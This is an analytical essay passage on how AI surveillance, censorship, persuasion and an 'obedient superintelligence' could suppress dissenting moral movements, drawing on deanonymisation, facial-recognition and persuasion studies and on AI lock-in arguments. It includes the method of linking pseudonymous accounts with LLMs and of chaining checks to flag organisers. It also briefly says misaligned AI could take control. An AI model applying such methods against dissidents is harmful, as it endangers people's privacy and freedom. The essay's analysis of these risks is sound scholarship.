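The KGB took almost ten years to identify Sinyavsky and Daniel, and asked literary scholars for help. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, could automate this kind of deanonymisation, which means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a real person.

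To be able to check the answers, the researchers used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from what the users had written. An AI agent with web search then correctly named 226 of the users, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

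Larger tests asked models to find the right match in a fixed pool of candidates. The table gives recall, the share of people the model matches correctly, at 99 per cent precision, which means that only one in a hundred of its guesses is wrong. The older method adapts a well-known technique for linking anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Test | Candidates | Older method | LLM method |
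|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match the same people across Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match people's earlier and later Reddit comments | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About a third |

The film test was hard because the models had only people's opinions of films to work with. At 90 per cent precision, which allows more errors, they matched 3 per cent of people who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who write little, or say little about themselves, are therefore much harder to find.

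These results probably overstate the danger to a careful dissident. People who link a forum account to their employment history are not hiding, and in the main tests the right person was always in the pool. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, recall on those accounts would fall to about 9 per cent at 90 per cent precision. That is low for any one person but still worrying for a network of several hundred.

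The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent appeared to identify nine of the scientists, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches.

In the 1950s the FBI relied on Irma Wolf to tell it who was writing in *ONE* under pseudonyms. A modern police force might not need an informer if the contributors had also written online under their own names. Leaving out personal details would protect them, but moral movements often use such details to persuade people. Frederick Douglass could not have described slavery convincingly without saying where he had lived and who had owned him.

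### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measurement of AI's effect on protest predates today's language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared episodes of unrest across China with police purchases of facial-recognition software. The data covered 9,267 episodes between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

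Police bought more software in the quarter after local unrest, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and less software would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, some weather conditions make local unrest more likely. The researchers tested whether those conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more software.

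An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of police software reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter. When police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by other government departments. Watching a crowd seems to have done little to reduce unrest unless police could also identify the people in it.

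Unlike the weather, the software purchases were not random, so a police force that bought the software may have improved in other ways at the same time. The reduction of a quarter is only weakly significant in the study's simplest version, though adding some of the controls strengthens it. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data cover only public unrest, so they can't show whether fewer people held dissenting views.

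Events since then are consistent with a moderate effect. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) write in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that the authorities traced even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Officials visited them at home and warned them not to protest again, much as the KGB had done with its *profilaktika*. But the cameras had not prevented the protests. On 7 December the government lifted many of the restrictions, though it continued to detain or pressure some of the protesters.

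The same year, officials in Henan province reportedly used China's Covid app to stop a protest before it began. The app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could bar them from travelling. When customers of several failing rural banks planned to demonstrate, the officials reportedly turned their codes red. To do this, they needed a list of customers and control of the app, but they didn't need to predict anyone's behaviour. It caused a scandal because the customers could see that their codes had turned red.

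### From cameras to "city brains"

Chinese cities are trying to combine their separate sources of information in systems they call "city brains". The one in Shanghai's Pudong district had access to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021, according to press reports that Ryan and colleagues cite. A 2023 contract for one town in the district required software to monitor gatherings in real time and raise an alarm, but didn't specify which gatherings should trigger it.

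A contract shows what officials wanted to buy, not how well it works, and police announcements call for the same caution. In 2020 the newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reported that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. This is plausible, since the police already had his photograph, but one success doesn't show how often the system fails. In 2025 many police bureaus announced that they had added the Chinese language model DeepSeek to their systems, for uses including assessing risks and deploying officers. Ryan and colleagues think such uses are still at a fairly early stage.

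Some systems also make it harder for officials to be lenient. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who disagrees with a software recommendation to prosecute must explain why and send the explanation to a superior for approval. Prosecutors can still decline to prosecute, but doing so now takes more work and leaves a record.

### Automated censorship

AI has advanced further in censorship than in most kinds of policing. Chinese platforms use it to scan text, images and video, and can remove banned material within seconds. They also use it on private conversations. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user whose joke to a colleague about Xi and immortality vanished from the sender's phone and never arrived. Another user tried the same phrase with the same result. Two users' accounts can't show how common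 such blocking is, but they show that a message can be blocked before anyone reads it.

The software still makes crude mistakes. In Truex's interview, the Stanford political scientist Jennifer Pan recalls asking DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the whole conversation, including the ticket prices, disappeared.

Platforms therefore keep human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still wanted people to interpret satire, coded language and changes in what was politically sensitive. The researchers expect this need to shrink. The state is paying for models that can handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because companies have little commercial reason to build them.

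Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in a paper also called *AI-tocracy*, tested a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells to others. They found that its decisions often differed from those of human censors, and concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Such a system could fail to delete a dissident's post and still add the dissident to a list.

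### Russia, Iran, India and the United States

In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin staged a one-man protest on the Moscow metro, and the Russian authorities used facial recognition to identify him. A lone protester would once have had a fair chance of leaving unidentified. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) report in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that Glukhin won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, after Russia had stopped recognising the court.

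After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI-equipped street cameras to detect women who broke its dress code. Many women kept breaking it, and the cameras did not prevent an uprising in January 2026 that spread to all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people, rather than to its technology.

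In March 2020 India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that police had used facial recognition to identify more than 1,100 people after riots in Delhi, comparing footage with photographs from voter and driving-licence records. Those records covered people who had never been suspected of anything, so police could identify someone they had never encountered before.

American agencies have long had more data than they could read. Patel points out that they can buy much of it from companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for extended records of a phone's location, so he goes too far in saying that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a phone company. The government has also used AI to monitor political speech. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using it to review the social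 media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas and other groups it designates as terrorist.

### Do false alarms protect dissidents?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI can confirm the identity of a known suspect but is far less reliable at picking out future dissidents from a whole population. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are organising a forbidden movement, and a test correctly flags 99 per cent of organisers and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 organisers along with about a million other people, so only about one in 100 of those flagged would be an organiser.

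Suppose a monitoring system screens 100 million people, 10,000 of whom are organisers, and classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It flags 9,900 organisers, but also 999,900 other people. Only about one flagged person in a hundred is an organiser, so police who arrested everyone flagged would mostly be arresting people who are not organisers.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. They are right if "perfect" means free of errors, but the police can run more than one test. The next table shows what happens if they run two more checks, each 99 per cent accurate and independent of the others, on everyone still flagged.

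| After | Organisers still flagged | Others still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 9,900 | 999,900 |
| Second check | 9,801 | 9,999 |
| Third check | 9,703 | 100 |

The police now have a list of about 9,800 people, 99 per cent of whom are organisers, and have missed fewer than 300.

Human investigators could in principle have done this. If each of the million checks took ten hours, the work would occupy about 5,600 officers for a year, which a force the size of the Stasi could have managed. Most governments would not spend so much on a list that was 99 per cent wrong. But Lermen and colleagues paid only $1 to $4 per search, and at that price a million checks would cost $1 million to $4 million. Assessing someone's politics is harder than finding their name, but a government could easily afford even ten times as much.

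The calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. An organiser's sister may visit the same flat, phone the same people and read the same books. A historian of the movement may also look suspicious on every measure. Suppose one in ten of the people wrongly flagged at first is like this, and every later check flags them too. About 100,000 innocent people would then remain on the final list, and only about one person in eleven would be an organiser. More checks of the same kind would not help, so the police would need different evidence, such as an informer's report or the contents of a message.

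Organisers can also learn what triggers the test and avoid it by changing their slang, routes or apps. A system that caught 99 per cent of them last year may therefore catch far fewer this year.

A list full of mistakes protects dissidents only if the authorities care about mistakes. Pan says Chinese officials tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a real threat. In Xinjiang, where the government has detained Uyghurs on a mass scale, early versions of one policing system wrongly labelled some people high risk, and officers had orders to follow the system without question.

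When false alarms lead the police to punish people wrongly, those people may turn against the government. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, points out in the same interview that more accurate surveillance might therefore cause less backlash and become stronger. Cheap checks would make organisers easier to find and leave fewer people around them angry at the government.

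### What the systems still miss

End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, still prevents a government from scanning conversations in bulk. WeChat does not use it, so its owner can read and block what people send. Encryption usually hides what people say but not necessarily whom they contact or when, so in Schneier's terms it can stop spying while leaving much of the surveillance in place. It also doesn't protect messages if the police seize an unlocked phone or someone in the group passes them on.

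AI monitoring still cannot capture conversations that no device records. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people leaving their phones at home and meeting in person, as the Greek Catholics met behind closed curtains. Street cameras may show who entered the building, but not what they discussed.

Monitoring can also fail when records are kept in separate databases. The FBI had the information to identify Harry Hay as Mattachine's founder but never connected its two sets of records on him. Ryan and colleagues think that combining data across Chinese departments and regions is at least as hard as collecting it. Officials may also corrupt the data by hiding incidents if their superiors reward calm, or by exaggerating threats if their superiors reward vigilance.

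Repression can degrade the data used to train monitoring systems. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, argue that censorship and propaganda make a country's information more uniform, which affects any AI trained on it. A model learns to recognise dissent from examples, and people who fear punishment avoid writing them.

Eddie Yang tested AI censorship with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a real censorship model from a Chinese company. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that training the model on more censored posts barely improved it. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when people suddenly said things they had kept to themselves.

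Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could write more freely, significantly improved the model. A censor can therefore use posts on foreign platforms to learn what its own citizens are afraid to say. Law thinks this only partly solves the censor's problem, because people inside China use different slang and coded phrases. He advises Chinese users of foreign platforms to write plainly so that censors don't learn their codes.

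This gap has probably narrowed since Yang's test. A general language model is trained on a great deal of open political argument from around the world, and needs fewer examples of each new phrase. It would still have the most trouble with an idea that was new everywhere. In 1950, software would have had very little writing from which to learn to recognise Hay's claim that gay people were an oppressed minority. But software with access to the right cameras could have detected that the same five men kept meeting.

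## Could an obedient superintelligence close the remaining gaps?

To close the Mattachine Society, the authorities would have had to detect that its five founders kept meeting, work out what the meetings were for, decide that they mattered and send officers who were willing to act. An obedient superintelligence could do most of this work. How easily dissenting moral movements could still survive would depend on what had protected them before: too few watchers, watchers who misunderstood what they saw, enforcers who hesitated, punishments that were too burdensome to carry out, or borders that the authorities could not cross.

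### Replacing the people a government relies on

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2023 Forethought essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes in detail how AI could keep an institution in power. Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become very unlikely to change for a very long time. The essay assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but its argument does not require superintelligence.

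Computers can copy data almost without error, so an institution could store many copies of a detailed record of its founders' values, or even of whole artificial minds that hold those values. It could then staff itself with AI systems that share those values, and test these systems constantly, reset them to earlier versions and have them check one another. If it were already far stronger than everyone else, it could also watch anyone who might threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years.

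The automated staff would close the gap left by enforcers who hesitate. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or police joined a rebellion or stood aside. AI systems that shared the government's goals would not change sides, and a government with enough of them could defeat any rebels who fought without such help.

Obedient machines would only partly have changed what happened in Leipzig in October 1989. The commanders there let the march pass after Berlin sent no clear order to attack. Machines would have needed an order too, and would presumably have asked for one. Automation removes the reluctance of clerks, police officers and soldiers, but not that of the leaders above them, who accounted for much of the hesitation in the historical cases. Gorbachev would not send tanks, and Stalin's successors were afraid to revive mass terror.

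An obedient superintelligence would also stop officials from exceeding their authority or neglecting their duties, as southern postmasters and Cincinnati's night watch did. If a government had wanted to protect abolitionist papers, obedient machines would have delivered the mail and guarded the printer.

The argument makes two large assumptions: that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and that developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only an easier version of this problem. The AI would not have to be much more capable than people, and a dominant institution could ban competing systems, so it could use slow and expensive methods to check its own. Commanders who wanted a superintelligence would face the harder version, because they might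 not understand what they were checking. If alignment fails, AI systems would probably take control themselves.

The essay claims that lock-in is feasible but does not claim that it is likely. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, puts the chance of "stable totalitarianism", a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia, at below 1 per cent over about the next century. It describes the calculation as highly simplified.

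### A watcher for every person

Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 for a full year. Doing this for eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion, seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade.

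The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a cheaper system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software would interpret the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who could question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People could take the tag off only where other sensors could watch them. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP.

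The price of computing would have to fall about 626-fold from its 2022 level for a human-level AI watcher to become that cheap. That would take about 11 years at the fastest historical rate and 36 at the slowest. A government could probably afford near-total coverage sooner, because simple software could ignore people who were asleep or washing up and pass only unusual events to a more capable system.

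80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that technology gives rebels new tools too, including encrypted messages. The tag would also get around encryption, because a camera on the sender's chest could record a message before the phone encrypted it.

Bostrom wanted to prevent mass murder, not dissent. He asks what would happen if someone discovered an easy way to destroy a city with common materials. If even one person in a million wanted to do it, the threat of punishment would not be enough, and the police would have to intercept every attempt. He acknowledges that the same surveillance system could deny people with unpopular beliefs a "refuge in anonymity", and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

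He also limits his argument to suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. This limit would not protect a dissenting moral movement, since most Americans strongly condemned homosexuality in 1950. If an obedient superintelligence replaced the freedom officers, its commanders could also extend the search from explosives to banned books with a single instruction.

A superintelligence would misunderstand much less than earlier watchers did. It could follow coded slang, recognise a joke, connect two FBI files on the same man, and better distinguish an organiser from the organiser's sister. But it could not know what sensors had not recorded, and it would still have trouble predicting decisions people had not yet made, such as whether to join the Leipzig marches.

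### Would the commanders need to suppress ideas?

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone so closely. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength, or escaping to parts of space it did not control. Authoritarian governments censor ideas partly because ideas can turn soldiers and officials against them. If those soldiers and officials are reliable machines, people can believe what they like without endangering the government.

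The commanders could then still choose to suppress a new moral view, but they would not have to do so to stay in power. This weakens the claim that an obedient superintelligence would necessarily end moral change. But commanders who have nothing to fear from the public also don't need to listen to it. Solidarity mattered because Poland's government could not run the country without its workers. Under automated rule, a movement of the same size might be legal and still unable to change any law, unless the commanders had chosen to keep elections, which the essay treats as compatible with a system that prevents revolutions.

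Finnveden and colleagues also allow for two exceptions in which ideas might be dangerous. The first is that the institution might need to restrict knowledge of certain technologies, such as AI better than its own. The second, which they consider unlikely, is that its AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, so the institution might have to prevent people from inventing or spreading those arguments. Moral movements would then be an obvious target, because a good argument that the commanders were acting wrongly might change the AI systems' values.

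### Persuasion instead of punishment

Commanders who did want to suppress a view would still face some of the old drawbacks of punishment. Machines could make arrests easy, and an automated economy would not need the prisoners' labour. But prisoners have families, trials can create martyrs, and other governments may object. If the commanders cared about any of this, they might prefer to change people's minds.

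Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well chatbots can change people's political opinions. Their three experiments involved nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to persuade the person it was talking to, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. They then compared participants' opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of people who had no such conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points. A month after one experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift remained.

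Models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's opinion most. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

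Making models larger helped less. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add fewer than five if the trend continued. A superintelligence might discover methods that no model used in 2025, but the trend gives no reason to expect that greater intelligence would let a machine talk anyone into anything.

Later experiments went beyond political opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations changed people's moral judgments and that the changes were still present 14 days later. Earlier research had found that the effects of conforming to other people usually fade within about three days. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes, in experiments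 that included petitions.

A nine-minute chat would probably not have changed the mind of Larisa Zaitseva, who left her home to print Bibles in an attic and went to prison for it. But a government that could win over a movement's listeners would not have to convert its founders. In the earlier samizdat example, where circulation doubled every round, persuading half of the typists to stop would have ended the growth without a search or an arrest. Persuasion could also interfere with formation, which prison often did not affect.

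People resist persuasion more when they recognise it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, in two studies with 3,208 people in total, that a general warning about AI's persuasive potential helped people resist it. Citizens who knew that an official chatbot worked for the police would presumably trust it less. In a free country, a newspaper can publish that warning, and people can check the chatbot's claims elsewhere. Both would be much harder if the commanders controlled every chatbot, search engine and news service.

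### Rivals and successors

Garrison's press, Radio Liberty and *Der Kreis* were all outside the reach of the governments they troubled. Greater intelligence does not close this gap unless the people commanding the superintelligence also gain power over other countries. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the existence of freer countries was also a main reason totalitarian governments changed from within.

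Caplan's chapter "The totalitarian threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last longer. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed mainly because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let farming return largely to private hands. Caplan rejects the idea that economic failure forced these changes, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

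The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer societies were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to see this for themselves. A government could prevent this comparison by cutting its country off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and eventually fall dangerously far behind them.

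An obedient superintelligence might ease this dilemma. A closed country with its own automated researchers would need foreign ideas and officials who travel less than it does now. But a rival with similar AI could still shelter exiles, broadcast across the border and show that another way of life is possible.

For this reason, Caplan saw world government as the greatest political danger. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate dropped to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and rose to 25 per cent if it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously. But they show how much he thinks depends on having other countries for comparison.

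In a 2006 paper, Bostrom suggested that a country with a breakthrough in a field such as AI might subdue the rest of the world. Caplan replied in his chapter that modern communications would make it very hard for a country to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. They disagree about how long one country's lead would last, which has little to do with how obedient its AI is.

Caplan also doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian governments last longer. He argued that the Soviet Union after Stalin showed a government could keep a country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The KGB's own figures for the early 1970s suggest an even smaller number, about 600 criminal punishments a year. Caplan thought the real threat came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. But his argument is about the survival of governments, not of dissenting movements.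 Better surveillance might have ended the *Chronicle of Current Events* ten years earlier without keeping the Communist Party in power any longer.

Caplan thought brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose the sceptics. A superintelligence that had watched every rising official for decades could expose many of them too, but it might still have missed Gorbachev. His full intentions when he took power in 1985 remain unclear, and he himself may not have known how far his reforms would go.

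Caplan also suggested that medicine could avoid the problem of succession by keeping a dictator alive. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. That average includes many dictators who lose power for reasons other than ageing, so it is weak evidence about Stalin and Mao, who both ruled until they died.

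### Whose wishes would it carry out?

Commanders could not list in advance every moral view they would hate, because nobody has thought of some of them yet. A Soviet official asked in 1960 to list dangerous ideas would probably have left out Volpin's proposal that citizens insist that the government obey its own constitution. An obedient superintelligence would therefore have to work out what its commanders would want in cases they had never considered.

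Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the founders' judgment in a digital mind, such as a simulation of a founder's brain or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. When a new case arose, the institution would start fresh copies, describe the case to each in a different way and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts depended on the order of the arguments, the institution could choose a safe option and keep its systems away from the subject. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical inquiry altogether.

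Greater intelligence would help the system predict what its commanders would dislike. A system that had studied Andropov for years could probably have predicted what he would think of Volpin's meeting. But sometimes a commander has no settled opinion to predict, because their reaction would depend on who raised the idea and how. The system would then have to ask or guess. Suppressing everything its commanders might dislike would also destroy ideas they would have welcomed or ignored, while waiting for a clear answer would give the new view time to spread.

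Commanders may also disagree, as Jackson and Calhoun did about how to stop abolitionist mail. Suppose an obedient superintelligence has five commanders, and each has the same independent chance of wanting to suppress a particular new view. The table shows how likely suppression is under three rules for settling disagreements.

| Chance that each commander wants suppression | Any one can order it | A majority must agree | All five must agree |
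|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |

Real commanders would often think alike, since people in power tend to choose colleagues who share their views. This would bring the three results closer together, but the rule would still make a large difference. The system's intelligence does not determine which rule it should follow, so the commanders have to settle that among themselves, and the most powerful may not accept a vote.

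Commanders may lose interest in enforcing an order. In the past this often helped dissenters, as when police stopped enforcing blasphemy laws. An obedient superintelligence could enforce every law at once, so an order could remain in force for decades after everyone who cared about it had forgotten it. Commanders can also act on a mild dislike more easily when enforcement takes little effort. Trajan told Pliny not to search for Christians, but he might have decided differently if a search had required no soldiers and no magistrates' time.

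If the commanders changed their minds, an obedient system would follow them. With such a system, Gorbachev could have introduced his reforms without overcoming reluctant officials. Commanders who wanted to prevent such a reversal could tell the AI to keep pursuing their goals after their deaths, a possibility that 80,000 Hours describes. The AI would then be following fixed instructions and no longer obeying anyone alive.

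Some commanders would hesitate to give a machine that much power, particularly if the instructions also bound them while they lived. But they would not have to decide all at once. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a government could first make its rule stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend it to a few centuries. In the same way, a temporary ban on a moral view could become permanent if each generation of commanders found it easy to renew.

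## Would new moral views still form and spread?

Commanders with an obedient superintelligence could learn of almost any new moral view while only one or two people held it. What happened next would depend on how the commanders responded and on what moral change requires. Philosophers disagree about what it requires, and near-total surveillance looks much more damaging on some of their accounts than on others.

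### What moral change needs

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people should be free to act on their opinions as well as hold them, as long as they do so at their own risk and without injuring others. He called for "experiments of living" because he thought people find out what a way of life is worth by trying it. He expected very few experiments to improve on custom, but thought that without the people who made those few, "human life would become a stagnant pool".

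Punishment would stop such experiments, while monitoring alone would leave people free to try them. But Mill feared they might lose the wish to. He wrote that everyone in his England lived "as under the eye of a hostile and dreaded censorship", by which he meant their neighbours more than the police. In his account, people asked what others of their rank usually did, until it no longer occurred to them to want anything else. Researchers have measured modest chilling effects since 2013, which suggest that being watched would hinder the formation of new moral views without ending it.

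In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that we can recognise progress by looking at how a change came about, without assuming our own values are right. A change deserves more trust if it came from trying out new arrangements or correcting a bias.

Elizabeth Anderson is most concerned about the bias of powerful people, who tend to confuse what suits them with what is right. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she gives the example of Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French opponent of slavery. He wanted women to have equal rights at once but thought slaves should wait decades for their freedom, even though he agreed that slavery violated their rights.

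Anderson's remedy is "contention", in which people at the bottom show by their actions that they reject the rules. Slaves kept escaping north, and few if any free workers went south to be enslaved, even though slaveholders wrote at length that slaves were better off than northern workers. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Tam quotes Anderson's view that the powerful won't really listen "until they no longer have the power to routinely enforce their desires". Cameras alone would not prevent contention, and might even record it for a wider audience. But if the authority used them to stop every escape and every march as soon as it began, it would never lose that power.

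Tam doubts that Anderson's account fits the British campaign against the slave trade, which began in 1787 and won a ban in 1807. Most of the campaigners were white Britons, and slaves in the colonies could not take part as equals. Tam thinks many Britons already knew slavery was wrong but went along with it because their society did, and that the campaigners succeeded by getting them to see the trade as a stain on national honour. If she is right, for such a movement to spread, people need to hear appeals to a shared identity and see their neighbours respond. Monitoring alone wouldn't prevent that, but punishing the first people to speak would.

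Philip Kitcher (2022) sees moral progress as solving problems, without any need for a final ideal. He distinguishes exclusion, where society ignores the complaints of oppressed people, from false consciousness, where oppressed people accept society's judgment of them and don't complain. His book *Moral Progress* proposes democratic contractualism, a method in which everyone affected by a moral problem, or someone representing their perspective, discusses it using the best available information and seeks an outcome all can accept. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he thinks this method could have made past changes faster and more thorough.

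Monitoring could reduce exclusion, because a system that monitored everyone would at least detect every complaint, but it could make false consciousness worse. Mattachine's members had to talk to one another before they stopped thinking of themselves as defective, and many people would avoid such a conversation if they knew a stranger was listening, even one who would never punish them. Monitoring without punishment seems more likely to block this process than any other described here.

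Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, focus more on the conditions that make people receptive to new moral views. They think human hostility to outsiders works like the defences of water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour is a burden in safe water. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because people who grow up with signs of disease, violence or scarcity tend to limit their moral concern to their own group, while people who grow up in safety can extend it further.

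On this account, a superintelligence that ended poverty and caught epidemics early might make people more open to new moral claims. But Buchanan and Powell say safety and wealth are not enough. Britain at the time of abolition also had widespread literacy, free expression and a government that responded to public opinion. They also warn that people can believe in threats that don't exist, especially when someone powerful benefits from the belief. Commanders who controlled the news could keep a safe population frightened without arresting anyone.

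### One moral view under four arrangements

Ruth, a hypothetical school nurse, spends her days listening to children complain about their parents. She comes to believe that no child should be under the sole authority of one or two adults. She thinks several households should have an equal say in each child's upbringing, and that the child should be free to move between them. The law in her country treats this arrangement as neglect, and most people find the idea cruel.

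Ruth may be wrong. Children on many Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, used to sleep in communal houses instead of with their parents. Almost all the kibbutzim had ended this by the late 1990s, largely because parents wanted their children at home. But Ruth's proposal is different, and nobody in her country has tried it.

Suppose first that the commanders watch everyone and punish anybody who practises or defends Ruth's view. The system picks up Ruth mentioning it to her sister, and an official warns them both. As in the self-censorship model, a severe enough penalty would silence even someone much bolder. Ruth still believes it, and other nurses who hear the same complaints may reach the same conclusion, but they never learn about one another. Nobody asks her who would decide about an operation if the households disagreed, so she never has to improve her answer. The public hears of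 the idea only if the commanders adopt it or stop punishing people for it.

If people may argue for new moral views but not practise them, Ruth can publish under her own name. Allies help her work out what to do about operations, and children describe what is wrong with their present homes. Her opponents reply that the children would be even unhappier in the kind of home she proposes, and she has no local evidence against this. Marlinspike's point about experience applies more strongly here than it did to slavery, because much of Ruth's case concerns a way of life that nobody around her has lived.

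Ruth could still persuade the government to allow a trial. Her chances depend heavily on whether "free to argue" includes strikes, boycotts and blocked roads. Anderson says that white southerners who wanted to keep segregation were happy to discuss it forever, because talking changed nothing. The government might likewise let Ruth publish for forty years without changing anything in response.

Suppose the commanders watch everyone but let people argue for new moral views and practise them. Ruth and three other families begin raising their seven children together. The police leave them alone, though the neighbours may not. If anyone can look at the recordings, the families will live under the kind of censorship Mill described. If only the authority can, they will have more peace, as long as they trust that a harsher government will never inherit the files. The Gestapo inherited the files of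 more tolerant police forces.

The recordings could also supply excellent evidence, because they would show how often the children were ill, what they quarrelled about and which house they chose to sleep in. If children from ordinary homes kept asking to join and hardly any asked to leave, that would resemble the evidence from runaway slaves.

Someone would still have to interpret the records. After emancipation, as Tam explains, white observers took falling food production and shorter working hours as signs that former slaves were unfit for freedom. Anderson attributes these changes to the freed people growing a wider range of crops to feed themselves, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson argues that experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them. Officials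 might judge Ruth's households by exam results, while the children cared more about having someone to turn to. If the families and their critics could all use the records, her view could win acceptance by example, or fail quickly and spare other families from trying it.

Finally, suppose the commanders look for criticism. The system might detect the problem before Ruth does, because it records thousands of children in different towns making the same complaint. It could publish the complaints without names, invite Ruth and her opponents to design a trial together, and report the results to everyone. This is close to the conversation Kitcher wants. Her idea might become law within a few years of the first complaint, and it is hard to see how secrecy would help.

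But Ruth's view threatens parents, so the commanders can consider it without risking their own power. If she went on to argue that no adult should be under the sole authority of a few commanders either, nothing would oblige them to act on her criticism, even though they had asked for it. They could also stop asking, as Mao did after the Hundred Flowers Campaign.

### Routes that need no hidden group

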